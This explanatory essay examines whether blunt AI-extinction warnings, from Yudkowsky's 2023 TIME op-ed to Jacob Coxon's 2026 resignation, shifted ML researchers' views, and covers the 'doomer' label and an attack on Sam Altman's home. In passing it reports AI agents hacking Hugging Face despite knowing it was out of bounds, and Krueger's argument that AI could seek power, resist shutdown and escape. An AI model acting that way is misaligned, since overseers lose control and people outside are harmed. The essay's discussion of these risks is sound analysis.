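If researchers' own interests explained their attitudes, those who work for companies should be the most dismissive. In Field's survey, company researchers were the most likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, as this predicts, but they agreed least that safety work often wastes time. Their averages are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that only 14 of them answered. If one of the 14 had answered 5 instead of 1 on the question about wasted time, their average would have matched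 that of the safety researchers.

The University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers is a better test, and its results are mixed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. They do not report a sector difference on extinction, but only about 3% of all respondents named it as their main worry, so a modest difference would have been hard to detect. Requiring AI companies to get creators' explicit permission to train models on their work would cost the companies a great deal, yet 43% of industry researchers supported it, not significantly fewer than the 47% of academics who did.

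Comparing academia with industry may understate the effect of financial interest, because academics also depend on industry for funding and for their students' jobs. People also choose employers partly based on what they already believe, so a difference in opinion between the sectors need not mean that salaries changed anyone's mind. Still, money from AI seems unlikely to explain the hostility of Emily Bender or Timnit Gebru, who attack AI companies as fiercely as talk of extinction.

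Financial interest is an even weaker explanation for alarm among people who are paid to build AI. At a tense meeting in May 2026, OpenAI's staff pressed the company to explain its links to Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. In July, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter the network Brockman was funding. Brockman later withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future because of the staff's anger, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

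These employees may also gain from regulation, because strict rules would keep smaller competitors out. But if self-interest explains both support for regulation and opposition to it, it cannot be used to predict which side a researcher will take.

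## The view that plain warnings were worth the hostility they caused

Some of the bluntest advocates think their side was too timid for too long, whereas Amodei thinks the most alarming voices set their own cause back. The blunt advocates accept that plain warnings make enemies. But they think many ML researchers avoided the subject of extinction because it was embarrassing to raise, and that advocates who softened their warnings helped to keep it embarrassing. In their view, someone had to speak plainly before others would, and some people were bound to resent whoever did.

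### Why worried researchers might stay silent

Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2022 Twitter exchange that plain warnings were worth the hostility they caused. Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician and entrepreneur, had asked what people thought of a critic who accused groups building AGI of knowingly endangering the world. One person replied that the builders were not really aware of the risks because nobody had laid out the case clearly. Another said it was hard to convince people of something their salaries depended on not understanding. Bensinger thought there were already more than enough introductions to the subject. He also thought salaries played only a small role, since researchers could talk far more about AGI without coming anywhere near quitting their jobs.

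Bensinger thought the main problem was that researchers were slow to learn that their colleagues had changed their minds. Those who became worried seldom said so, because AGI sounded weird and colleagues might take the worry as an attack on their field. He also thought researchers were torn between talking AI up, which made their work seem important, and talking it down, which made them seem serious. They dodged this conflict, he thought, by quibbling over the term "AGI", by saying AI's huge effects would come at some unspecified date, or by calling the subject irresponsible speculation.

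His remedy was to "throw a brick through the Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without losing their standing. He thought Stephen Hawking had failed to break the silence in 2014 because he sounded as if he was trying hard to be sober, so listeners inferred that the subject was risky to discuss. Elon Musk succeeded by saying that AGI was like "summoning the demon". Journalists waited for the ridicule to start, but it never really did.

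Musk may have made AI risk easier for journalists to discuss without making it easier for researchers. By 2015 Krakovna was complaining that the media kept returning to the same few celebrities, and some of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 blamed fiction and poor reporting for the public's fears. The careful, private conference in Puerto Rico also came soon after Musk's remark, so it is hard to say which did more to make the subject easier to discuss.

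ML researcher David Krueger gave a similar account of the silence in *Facing AI extinction*, published in New Scientist in April 2023. Krueger recalled knowing the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assuming that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, Krueger concluded that their reasons were mainly cultural and historical. Krueger thought, as the AAAI report later did, that past hype had taught researchers not to ask what would happen if they replicated human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question, researchers dismissed them as ignorant, though in Krueger's experience the researchers often did not know the arguments themselves.

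Krueger's essay also answers the objection that people would keep AI as a tool. Many people might use a system with a 99% chance of making them enormously rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping and killing everyone. No safe experiment can settle whether a system would escape and kill everyone, so the worry is easy to dismiss in a field that relies on experiments.

Neither Bensinger nor Krueger measured how many researchers were privately worried. Krueger's story does show that silence can be misread, because he took it for informed disagreement. If many quiet researchers are worried, they would probably speak up once a colleague does, but a more forceful warning will mostly annoy them if they are unconvinced.

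### Counting gains and losses

Supporters of plain warnings accept that bluntness may infuriate people who already reject the argument, but think advocates had little chance of winning them over anyway. They care more about how undecided researchers respond, especially the young ones, who will be in the field longest. A commenter on Bensinger's argument, who worked at a large technology company, had the impression that colleagues aged 25 to 35 cared much more about the future than older ones did, but admitted having little data.

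As an invented example, suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. Quiet outreach wins over 50 of the undecided and offends nobody. Plain warnings win over 150 of the undecided, but make opponents of another 50 undecided researchers and 20 who had been concerned about extinction.

| Researchers (invented figures) | Before | After quiet outreach | After plain warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 200 | 250 | 330 |
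| Undecided | 500 | 450 | 300 |
| Opposed | 300 | 300 | 370 |

Plain warnings leave 80 more researchers concerned than quiet outreach does, even though they create 70 new opponents. If the losses stay the same, plain warnings do better than quiet outreach as long as they win over more than 70 of the 500 undecided researchers, or 14%.

But some opponents do more damage than others. Suppose that 100 of the original 300 opponents had ignored the subject until the warnings angered them, and that they and the 70 new opponents now campaign against AI safety. If each of these 170 people undoes half of what one concerned researcher achieves, together they cancel out the work of 85 concerned researchers, which is more than the advantage of 80. A single opponent who runs a large laboratory might cancel out many more.

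Relying on young researchers also takes time to work. A doctoral student may take 20 years to become as influential as the professor whom the warning annoyed. An advocate who expects a catastrophe within ten years can't wait that long, and should worry more about offending the professor.

The best-known recent blunt warning before September 2026 was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) noted that the book had been an instant bestseller, that a congressman had held it up in the chambers of Congress, and that Yoshua Bengio had praised it. This shows that a blunt message can sell, but it is poor evidence of how undecided researchers respond, since Bengio had been warning about extinction since 2023.

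### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A far larger audience heard the warning on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. In the posts Nolan quotes, he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but raced anyway because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

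Coxon also described the kind of silence Bensinger had complained about. In a post quoted by The Washington Times (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press, but he heard the same people "express fear privately". He suggested the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and urged researchers at the labs to call for different conditions.

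He worked at Anthropic only briefly, though accounts differ on how long. TechSpot (2026) reports that he moved there from OpenAI in July 2026, but The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* puts his time there at about four months. He told an interviewer that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from making the company sound powerful.

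The blogger paddo reports in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September. According to Lichtenberg, Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which carried a similar warning, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Paddo attributes the difference to senior people replying to confirm what Coxon had said, whereas former colleagues of the researchers who resigned earlier had mostly kept quiet.

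Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied, "Jacob is correct here", and confirmed that people at the company sincerely thought AI could wipe out humanity. He put the chance at over 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that this was one person's estimate, not a measurement or a company forecast. His reply carries weight because he was describing the state of his own work.

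Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees there tended to be more concerned. Julie Steele, of OpenAI's safety team, said the industry needed to slow down. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who was joining its board, warned that most people could die if someone built superintelligence without better alignment. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction was a reasonable estimate.

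Even Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But he wrote in an essay that week that pacing AI development did not mean halting it, whereas Coxon had suggested a temporary ban. They evidently agreed much more about the danger than about the remedy.

### Researchers who were not persuaded

Organised attacks on AI safety followed the resignation, but several well-known researchers also rejected the warning under their own names. Their earlier statements give some idea of whether the warning made them less receptive to concerns about AI safety.

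Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longstanding critic of language models, replied two days later. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, defended Coxon against attempts to "assassinate" his character. He valued the thread as testimony about what people at the labs believed, but thought their beliefs about extinction were wrong. Even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, he argued, someone would still have to explain how it could kill every human, and he had never seen a sophisticated explanation.

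Marcus also thinks plain warnings do harm besides causing hostility. He argues that a decade of "Doomer" talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more whenever someone says that AI will kill us all. He gives no evidence that investors were responding to the warnings rather than the products, so this is conjecture.

Marcus had reached this conclusion before. He reused passages from his year-old review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calling them "still quite relevant". The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023) reported that he told the news agency AFP in June 2023 that existential threats might be "overblown". But his attitude to the advocates may have hardened. He had signed the pause letter in 2023, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), but in 2026 he listed it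 among the Doomers' publicity successes and complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies".

Nathan Lambert made a more technical objection in Interconnects. Coxon and his supporters feared that AI would speed up AI research, which would produce better AI, and so on until nobody could follow what was happening. Lambert replied that this underrates how much human decisions slow the building of models and how uneven the models' abilities are. He expects AI to become superhuman in more areas, but with much smaller returns from self-improvement than its believers think, a view he had earlier called "lossy self-improvement". He conceded that people at the labs had forecast AI's progress better than he could have, but said this did not make their next forecast right.

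Lambert came closest to predicting a backlash. He thought the episode had pushed acceptable opinion in the AI community towards the extremes, and that more accelerationists would now dismiss all safety work as mass delusion. That left "a very narrow path" for people like him, who take AI's risks seriously but don't expect extinction. He may be right, but he was predicting other people's reactions, and his own opinion of the risks had not changed.

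Yann LeCun was the most scornful. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and formerly led AI research at Meta. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called effective altruism "super toxic", Amodei "deluded", and warnings from the heads of AI companies "incredibly destructive". He blamed the summer's break-ins by AI agents on badly designed test environments, and said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. A reader of Lambert's post quoted an investigation that conflicts with this, which found that the agents knew hacking the company Hugging Face was out of bounds but that this rarely stopped them.

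LeCun had said much the same before Coxon resigned. In June 2023 he called people who worried about extinction "preposterous", according to Kahn's *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* (2023). In May 2026 he was calling extinction fears "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). The attack on Amodei was more personal, but a question about a rival can easily draw a more personal answer.

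Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, was also unmoved. In an interview with Libération (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he called superintelligence science fiction and described such resignations as a "grand moralizing performance" by young people who already had their stock options. That was unfair to Coxon, who had given up his equity in Anthropic. Jordan traced his view to articles from 2019 in which he warned that the term "artificial intelligence" was misleading.

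None of the four became more sceptical about extinction, as far as their statements show. Marcus and perhaps LeCun became harsher about the people issuing the warnings, which would be dislike of the messenger rather than a backfire effect. But all four had published opinions to defend, so they were among the researchers least likely to change their minds in either direction. By their own reasoning, advocates who thought plain warnings were worth the hostility had already given up on persuading these four. The responses of researchers who had never taken a public position matter more, and we can't learn those from interviews with famous sceptics.

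### Attention and changed minds

The number of views doesn't show whether Coxon's first post persuaded ML researchers either. A view means that a post appeared on a screen, and one person may account for several. If, for example, 100,000 ML researchers each saw the post once, they would account for less than 0.1% of its 169 million views, so the total would look the same whether the post persuaded all of them or none.

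The endorsements are more informative, but most came from people who already held the view. Hubinger, Marks and Steele work on safety. Hinton had for years put the risk at 10% to 20%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted, and Amodei had put the chance of things going very badly at 25% a year earlier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom paddo counts among those who confirmed the warning, had called for a slower pace in a blog post two days before the resignation. More than 1,000 lab employees had already signed the July letter. Christiano did describe a change, but attributed it to recent progress in AI.

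Mowshowitz called the response a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already think once they see others doing so, as Bensinger had hoped a brick through the window would make them do. Lichtenberg offers a less flattering possibility, an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. In neither case does better evidence change people's minds, and both would produce the same burst of posts and headlines.

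The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, according to paddo. The first headlines therefore reflected planning as well as spontaneous interest, though Lambert saw nothing sinister in this and thought nobody involved had expected the thread to spread so far.

Attention can fade, too. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observed that people had moved on from the warnings of 2023 and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Six months later, extinction was back in the headlines. The subject was still drawing attention that November, when a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking gathered more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement,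 reported this in its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Advocates of plain speech can fairly say this made the subject easier to discuss. Finding out whether it also made more researchers concerned would require asking the same researchers before and after, as the organisers of Soares's Harvard talk did with their audience. The sample would have to include researchers who never post about AI risk, since the argument for bluntness depends on how many of them were already quietly worried.

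## The 2023 TIME op-ed and the spread of the word "doomer"

On 29 March 2023, more than three years before Coxon resigned, TIME published an op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His warning was even plainer than Coxon's, and his proposal was much more drastic. Critics soon singled out two sentences, one about an airstrike and one about nuclear war, so the op-ed is an obvious place to look for a backlash against blunt advocacy.

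### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky had declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little, though he considered a six-month pause better than none. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built an AI much smarter than humans under anything like current conditions. He guessed that making such a system safe might take 30 years or more, and argued that nobody could learn by trial and error because the first serious error would kill everyone.

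He therefore wanted governments to stop all large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. They would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips developers use to train AI) and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. He wanted to exempt systems trained only on problems in biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

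The controversial part of the op-ed was how Yudkowsky proposed to enforce the moratorium. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other countries should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted them to put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and to accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

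Yudkowsky wrote that states should be ready to carry out an airstrike to enforce the ban he proposed, even against a country that had never agreed to it. People often summarize this as a call to bomb data centres. The summary has some basis, but it is misleading because he wanted only states to use force and did not ask anyone to attack a data centre that existed in 2023.

On 30 March, Yudkowsky wrote that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that he had been frank about this so that opponents could argue that the plan was not worth the consequences. He distinguished lawful from unlawful force, rejected private violence, and warned that describing his proposal as "violence" might encourage terrorism. On 31 March, he denied having suggested nuclear strikes and said he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He was concerned that a nuclear-armed country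 might retaliate after a conventional strike on its data centre, and he thought that announcing the policy in advance would make a war caused by misunderstanding less likely. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

The two clarifications are hard to reconcile. Police enforce laws against people who are bound by them, but Yudkowsky conceded on the second day that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, but the United Nations Security Council had condemned that strike. A critic could therefore read the op-ed accurately and still object that it called for unlawful force.

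Press coverage varied in accuracy. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* quoted the airstrike passage at length. The headline is harsh but closer to what Yudkowsky wrote than the claim that he wanted to use nuclear weapons, since he did rank nuclear war as a lesser catastrophe than advanced AI.

### Violence, evidence and the company one keeps

Much of the online reaction was about violence. Mike Solana, a technology writer, said people in AI safety were going to get someone killed. He also said they could not really believe their own warnings, because if they did they would already be killing people. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, and others replied that a state enforcing a rule is different from a private citizen attacking someone.

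Some people who shared Yudkowsky's fears also disliked the proposal. In a discussion among effective altruists, one commenter pointed out that striking countries outside the treaty went well beyond enforcing it. Another, who was "genuinely frightened of AGI", thought risking nuclear war was insane for anyone who put the chance of doom below 20%.

The best-known ML researchers who spoke up in the following weeks argued mostly about evidence. One was Julian Togelius, who studies AI and video games at New York University. On 3 April, five days after the op-ed, Togelius discussed whether Elden Ring, a popular and violent video game, was an existential risk to humanity. Later that year, Togelius argued against safety laws in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023).

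The game is about 50 gigabytes, and nobody fully understands how it works. It can write to a player's hard drive and communicate over the internet, and it is full of characters willing to kill everyone. Nobody thinks it will take over the world, and Togelius asked why anyone should take that fear seriously about a future system distantly related to GPT-4. The usual answer is that the future system would be intelligent, but Togelius thinks people use this word for too many different abilities. They see that a system has one ability, such as writing fluently, and worry that it will have another, such as deceiving people or improving itself. Because they call both "intelligence", the first seems to be evidence for the second.

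Togelius asked advocates to drop the word and say which systems could improve themselves, by how much, and how they would gain power over people. That was a fair request in 2023, and AI developers have since partly answered it by building agents that pursue goals over long periods. Togelius also observed that existing systems were no more able than Elden Ring to have goals and spread over the internet, which is now the weakest part of the argument. The demand for a concrete account of how such a system would kill everyone has held up better, and Gary Marcus was still making it in September 2026.

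The post does not mention Yudkowsky's op-ed. The next day, Melanie Mitchell (2023), an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who did not co-author the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, recommended the post in a tweet as an excellent explanation of "why AI 'doomerism' is ill-conceived". Her tweet does not mention the op-ed either. In a sympathetic reply to the post, Yann LeCun argued that all intelligence is specialized and that being intelligent does not make a system want power. He added that a stupid thing can kill a clever one, as a virus can kill a person.

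LeCun also argued with Yudkowsky directly that April, in an exchange reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023). LeCun thought developers would obviously not design systems to dominate people. He said that until someone had a credible design for human-level AI, debating its safety was like discussing "the sex of angels". He added that if developers could not find a good way to make such systems safe, they would not deploy them.

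The exchange became personal. LeCun accused Yudkowsky of frightening teenagers, and Yudkowsky replied that LeCun's employer, Facebook, had contributed to a lot of teenage depression. Mowshowitz accused LeCun of bad faith, and some readers suggested that LeCun's salary kept him from understanding the argument. One reader objected that this was uncharitable to a co-inventor of deep learning. Neither LeCun nor Yudkowsky seems to have changed the other's opinion about AI, so this looks more like affective polarization, a growing dislike between camps, than a backfire effect.

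Some people objected to being associated with Yudkowsky. LeCun told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that Yoshua Bengio did not believe AI was at all likely to kill everyone. Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed the pause letter and written about risks to civilization. LeCun replied that Bengio was worried about political, economic and environmental disruption, and probably not about a "Yuddite-style" loss of control ("Yuddite" combines "Yudkowsky" and "Luddite"). This distinction let LeCun separate a colleague he respected from a group he despised. Within two months Bengio had signed the statement about extinction.

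An undated Twitter post made the same distinction as a joke, proposing an "AI Centrist Party" whose members would think it reasonable to worry about AI risk but not to retweet "Yud".

### Those who found it useful

The op-ed also had admirers. Roon, a pseudonymous writer who works in AI, praised its "intellectual honesty" and looked down on people who privately expected doom but would not say so. A reporter raised the op-ed at a White House press briefing. One commenter in the effective altruists' discussion predicted that it would alienate people and damage the field's credibility, but after seeing the attention it was getting, began to think it might bring much more money into alignment research.

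Another commenter sent the op-ed to four friends who did not work on AI. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought that experts' concern justified slowing down. A second agreed that AI needed safeguards, but found the piece overwrought and thought its argument skipped steps. This suggests that readers can dislike how a warning is written and still accept part of its conclusion, although four friends of one advocate are a small sample.

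ML researchers who became worried because of the op-ed are much harder to find. Bengio published an essay on slowing AI development a week after the op-ed appeared, but he attributes his change of mind to ChatGPT. In a video circulating by early April, Geoffrey Hinton called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. Both had worked in the field for decades and had better sources of information about AI than the op-ed.

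### What the word "doomer" does in an argument

"Doomer" is older than this dispute. In the 2000s people used it for those who expected oil shortages to bring down civilization, and later for pessimists about climate change. By April 2023 people in the AI debate were using several variants of the word. Togelius wrote of "the doomer argument" and of a "doomer discourse" that was crowding out other subjects, and Mitchell wrote of "doomerism". In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Andrew Ng, an ML researcher who co-founded Google Brain, complained that "AI doomsayers" had stoked widespread fear.

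Journalists helped spread the term "doomer". On 31 May, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, VentureBeat reported that top researchers were pushing back on the "doomer" narrative. The word was the reporter's and does not appear in any of the remarks quoted from those researchers. Thomas Dietterich, one of the researchers quoted, was using it himself by early 2024, when he criticized the AI Impacts survey.

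These critics shared a target but had different complaints, and saying only that they pushed back on doomers hides most of the differences. Dietterich was "baffled" by the statement, and thought industry and the press were overreacting to how fluent language models had become. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere for AI, accepted that some people should work on long-term risks but thought too many did, given how poorly anyone could estimate the danger. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face worried that companies would use talk of extinction to write their own rules. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, resented Hinton's "autumn-years redemption tour" because he had not stood by colleagues at Google who took risks earlier.

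People also use the word for worried people whose views differ widely. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told VentureBeat that the group was not monolithic. He said some, like Yudkowsky, believed AI had already crossed a threshold, while others, like Sam Altman, thought dangerous AI was still to come. Others were waiting to see, or saw no path to AGI without a breakthrough. For example, one researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and want independent testing of new models, while Yudkowsky expects everyone to die and wants a worldwide ban. If both are called doomers, an opponent can respond to the researcher by quoting Yudkowsky on airstrikes.

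The word "doomer" also blurs the difference between thinking that disaster is likely and thinking that nothing can prevent it. In The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, LeCun calls doomsayers "apocalyptic cults" whose followers grow depressed and give up. He also says that a small number of well-funded radicals have great influence over policymakers, and that this made it necessary to oppose them. People who lobby policymakers have not given up, so the two descriptions can hardly fit the same people.

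The distress seems to be real. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, had heard from people who were so sure AI would kill them within 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement. Members of an online forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, described panic, sleeplessness and months of grief. Ng reported in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that some high-school students were reluctant to work in AI because they had heard it might cause human extinction. This distress is a reason to warn people carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

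Researchers can also learn from labels where their colleagues stand. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng relayed a remark by Chris Manning, an AI researcher at Stanford, that the field had a large, quiet majority who built useful software and did not share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd". A young researcher who reads this could conclude that worrying about extinction means joining a noisy minority. Hooker said that the few people discussing existential threats at a leading ML conference in May 2023 had felt marginalized. But Jernite thought the publicity about extinction was putting social pressure on researchers who worked on current risks.

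Manning may have been right about the majority. *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be*, written for effective altruists, argued that nobody could still call the danger a fringe idea among experts. But Hooker said it was a "fringe topic" at that conference. Both could be accurate, because the most eminent researchers may be more worried than most conference attendees.

Researchers who use such labels can also be open to persuasion. Two months after complaining about doomsayers, Ng wrote that he had an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind. He arranged to speak with people who might explain how AI could cause extinction, and asked readers to suggest others.

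### Accepting the name or avoiding it

Some advocates of AI safety accepted the word "doomer". In an online discussion around June 2023, several of them looked for a name for their opponents that was equally short and implied as much respect. They tried "vroomers" and "foomers", and debated "deniers". One participant objected that "deniers" implied a body of evidence like that for climate change, which AI risk did not yet have. Another noticed that worried people tolerated "doomer" but nobody on the other side would tolerate "denier". Accepting a hostile name may make it hurt less, but it also means accepting that everyone who is worried belongs to one camp.

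Others distanced themselves from Yudkowsky. Jack Clark wrote in *Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult* that people who go into policy because AI might end the world "often don't recognize how completely crazy they sound", and that they show too little empathy for the policymakers they want to persuade. Clark co-founded Anthropic with Dario Amodei, who also distanced himself from "doomerism". Anthropic lobbies governments, which gives it a reason to avoid sounding like Yudkowsky, but its leaders also disagree with him because they think building powerful AI carefully is better than not building it.

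Campaigners who want to stop AI development also distance themselves from views and tactics they consider too extreme. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate American organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman for *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that the movement vetted volunteers and controlled its messages to avoid being associated with extreme views. She had expelled the two future founders of Stop AI because they wanted to break the law in peaceful protests. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that one of them, Sam Kirchner, was threatening to murder people at its offices. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year and has always been committed to nonviolence.

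### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outer gate. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. According to court documents, he was carrying a text that threatened Altman and discussed "our impending extinction". He allegedly wrote in it that if he was going to advocate for others to kill, he had to lead by example. He faced federal charges over the firebomb, and the city's district attorney said she would charge him with attempted murder.

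The headline of *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, called the suspect "a 20-year-old AI doomer". The report itself says only that he opposed AI and feared extinction. By then, "doomer" was also a common name for university professors who had signed a one-sentence statement.

PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect had no role in the group. He had joined its public forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said one had been flagged as "ambiguous". In December 2025, he wrote there that "We are close to midnight" and that it was time to act. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's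 largest single funder according to Goldman, also condemned the violence.

Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it might deter the next attacker. He wrote that fear about AI was justified, but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He did not limit this appeal to critics of AI.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that "the doomers" should look at what they had helped to incite, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Some people replied that AI executives had also warned of catastrophe. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, blamed the language of campaigners who want to pause or stop AI. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* quotes him as saying that he had been called a mass murderer every time he wrote about existential risk in recent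 months. Yudkowsky answered that society should not let the possible actions of "any madman" decide what people may say about important matters.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and longtime critic of effective altruists, came closest to connecting the attack with the op-ed. She told Goldman that when "prominent AI doomers" such as Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if a young, anxious follower turns to extreme action. She mentioned his 2025 book but not the op-ed. Neither she nor Krishnan nor Ball is an ML researcher, and none of them mentions the airstrike sentence in their quoted remarks.

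Apocalyptic warnings plausibly contributed to the attack, since the suspect allegedly wrote that extinction concerned him. But the charges do not establish which warnings he had read, or whether calmer ones would have frightened him less. Huge numbers of people have heard that AI could kill everyone, and hardly any have attacked anybody. Solana predicted in 2023 that the warnings would get someone killed, and the attack makes that fear look more reasonable. It does little to support his other claim, that anyone who truly believed the warnings would resort to violence.

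Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risks, thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community but said the community had to work actively to prevent radicalization. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. The word "doomer" does not distinguish between these groups.

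### What the op-ed changed

The op-ed appeared two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The pause letter was dated a week before the op-ed, but Yudkowsky describes it in his first sentence as published "today", so many researchers probably saw them within hours of each other. The table shows what the ML researchers discussed above were responding to.

| Researcher | Date in 2023 | Responding to | Main complaint |
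|---|---|---|---|
| Togelius | 3 April | The debate that GPT-4 had revived | "Intelligence" is too vague to support the argument |
| Melanie Mitchell | 4 April | Togelius's post | The same |
| Ng | April | The pause letter | The disasters are unlikely and the fear is overblown |
| LeCun | April | Yudkowsky on Twitter | People will be able to control AI, and the warnings frighten teenagers |
| Hooker, Riedl, Jernite, Dietterich | Late May | The one-sentence statement | Attention, power and lack of evidence |

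Only LeCun was arguing with Yudkowsky, and he was mainly disputing claims that Yudkowsky had been making for years. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, the two researchers discuss the letter's proposal, and Ng mentions worries about "evil sentient killer robots" as a more distant speculation. Ng had already dismissed such worries in 2015, comparing them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and he would almost certainly have opposed the pause without the op-ed. The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and late 2023 do little to isolate the op-ed's effect, because GPT-4 and both open letters also came out between them.

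The op-ed probably changed how people argued more than what they believed. Opponents could now quote its sentence about airstrikes against anyone worried about AI risk, and worried researchers had a new reason to distance themselves from Yudkowsky. Some researchers might also have kept quiet for fear of being asked about airstrikes, though that would leave no public record.

People used the label even when a warning did not mention airstrikes. The Center for AI Safety's statement proposed no ban and mentioned no use of force, but VentureBeat wrote about the "doomer" narrative the next day.

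## How safety-backed regulation met open-source and academic opposition

Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt his plan. California's legislature did pass an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Its sponsors included an offshoot of the Center for AI Safety. The bill did not propose a moratorium, but researchers at nine California campuses still signed a statement against it.

A law on powerful models affects researchers because many depend on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. Few university labs can afford to train a leading model, but with the weights they can examine how a model works internally, retrain it, or repeat another lab's experiment exactly. A company that offers its model only through a website allows much less of this, and may change the model halfway through a study.

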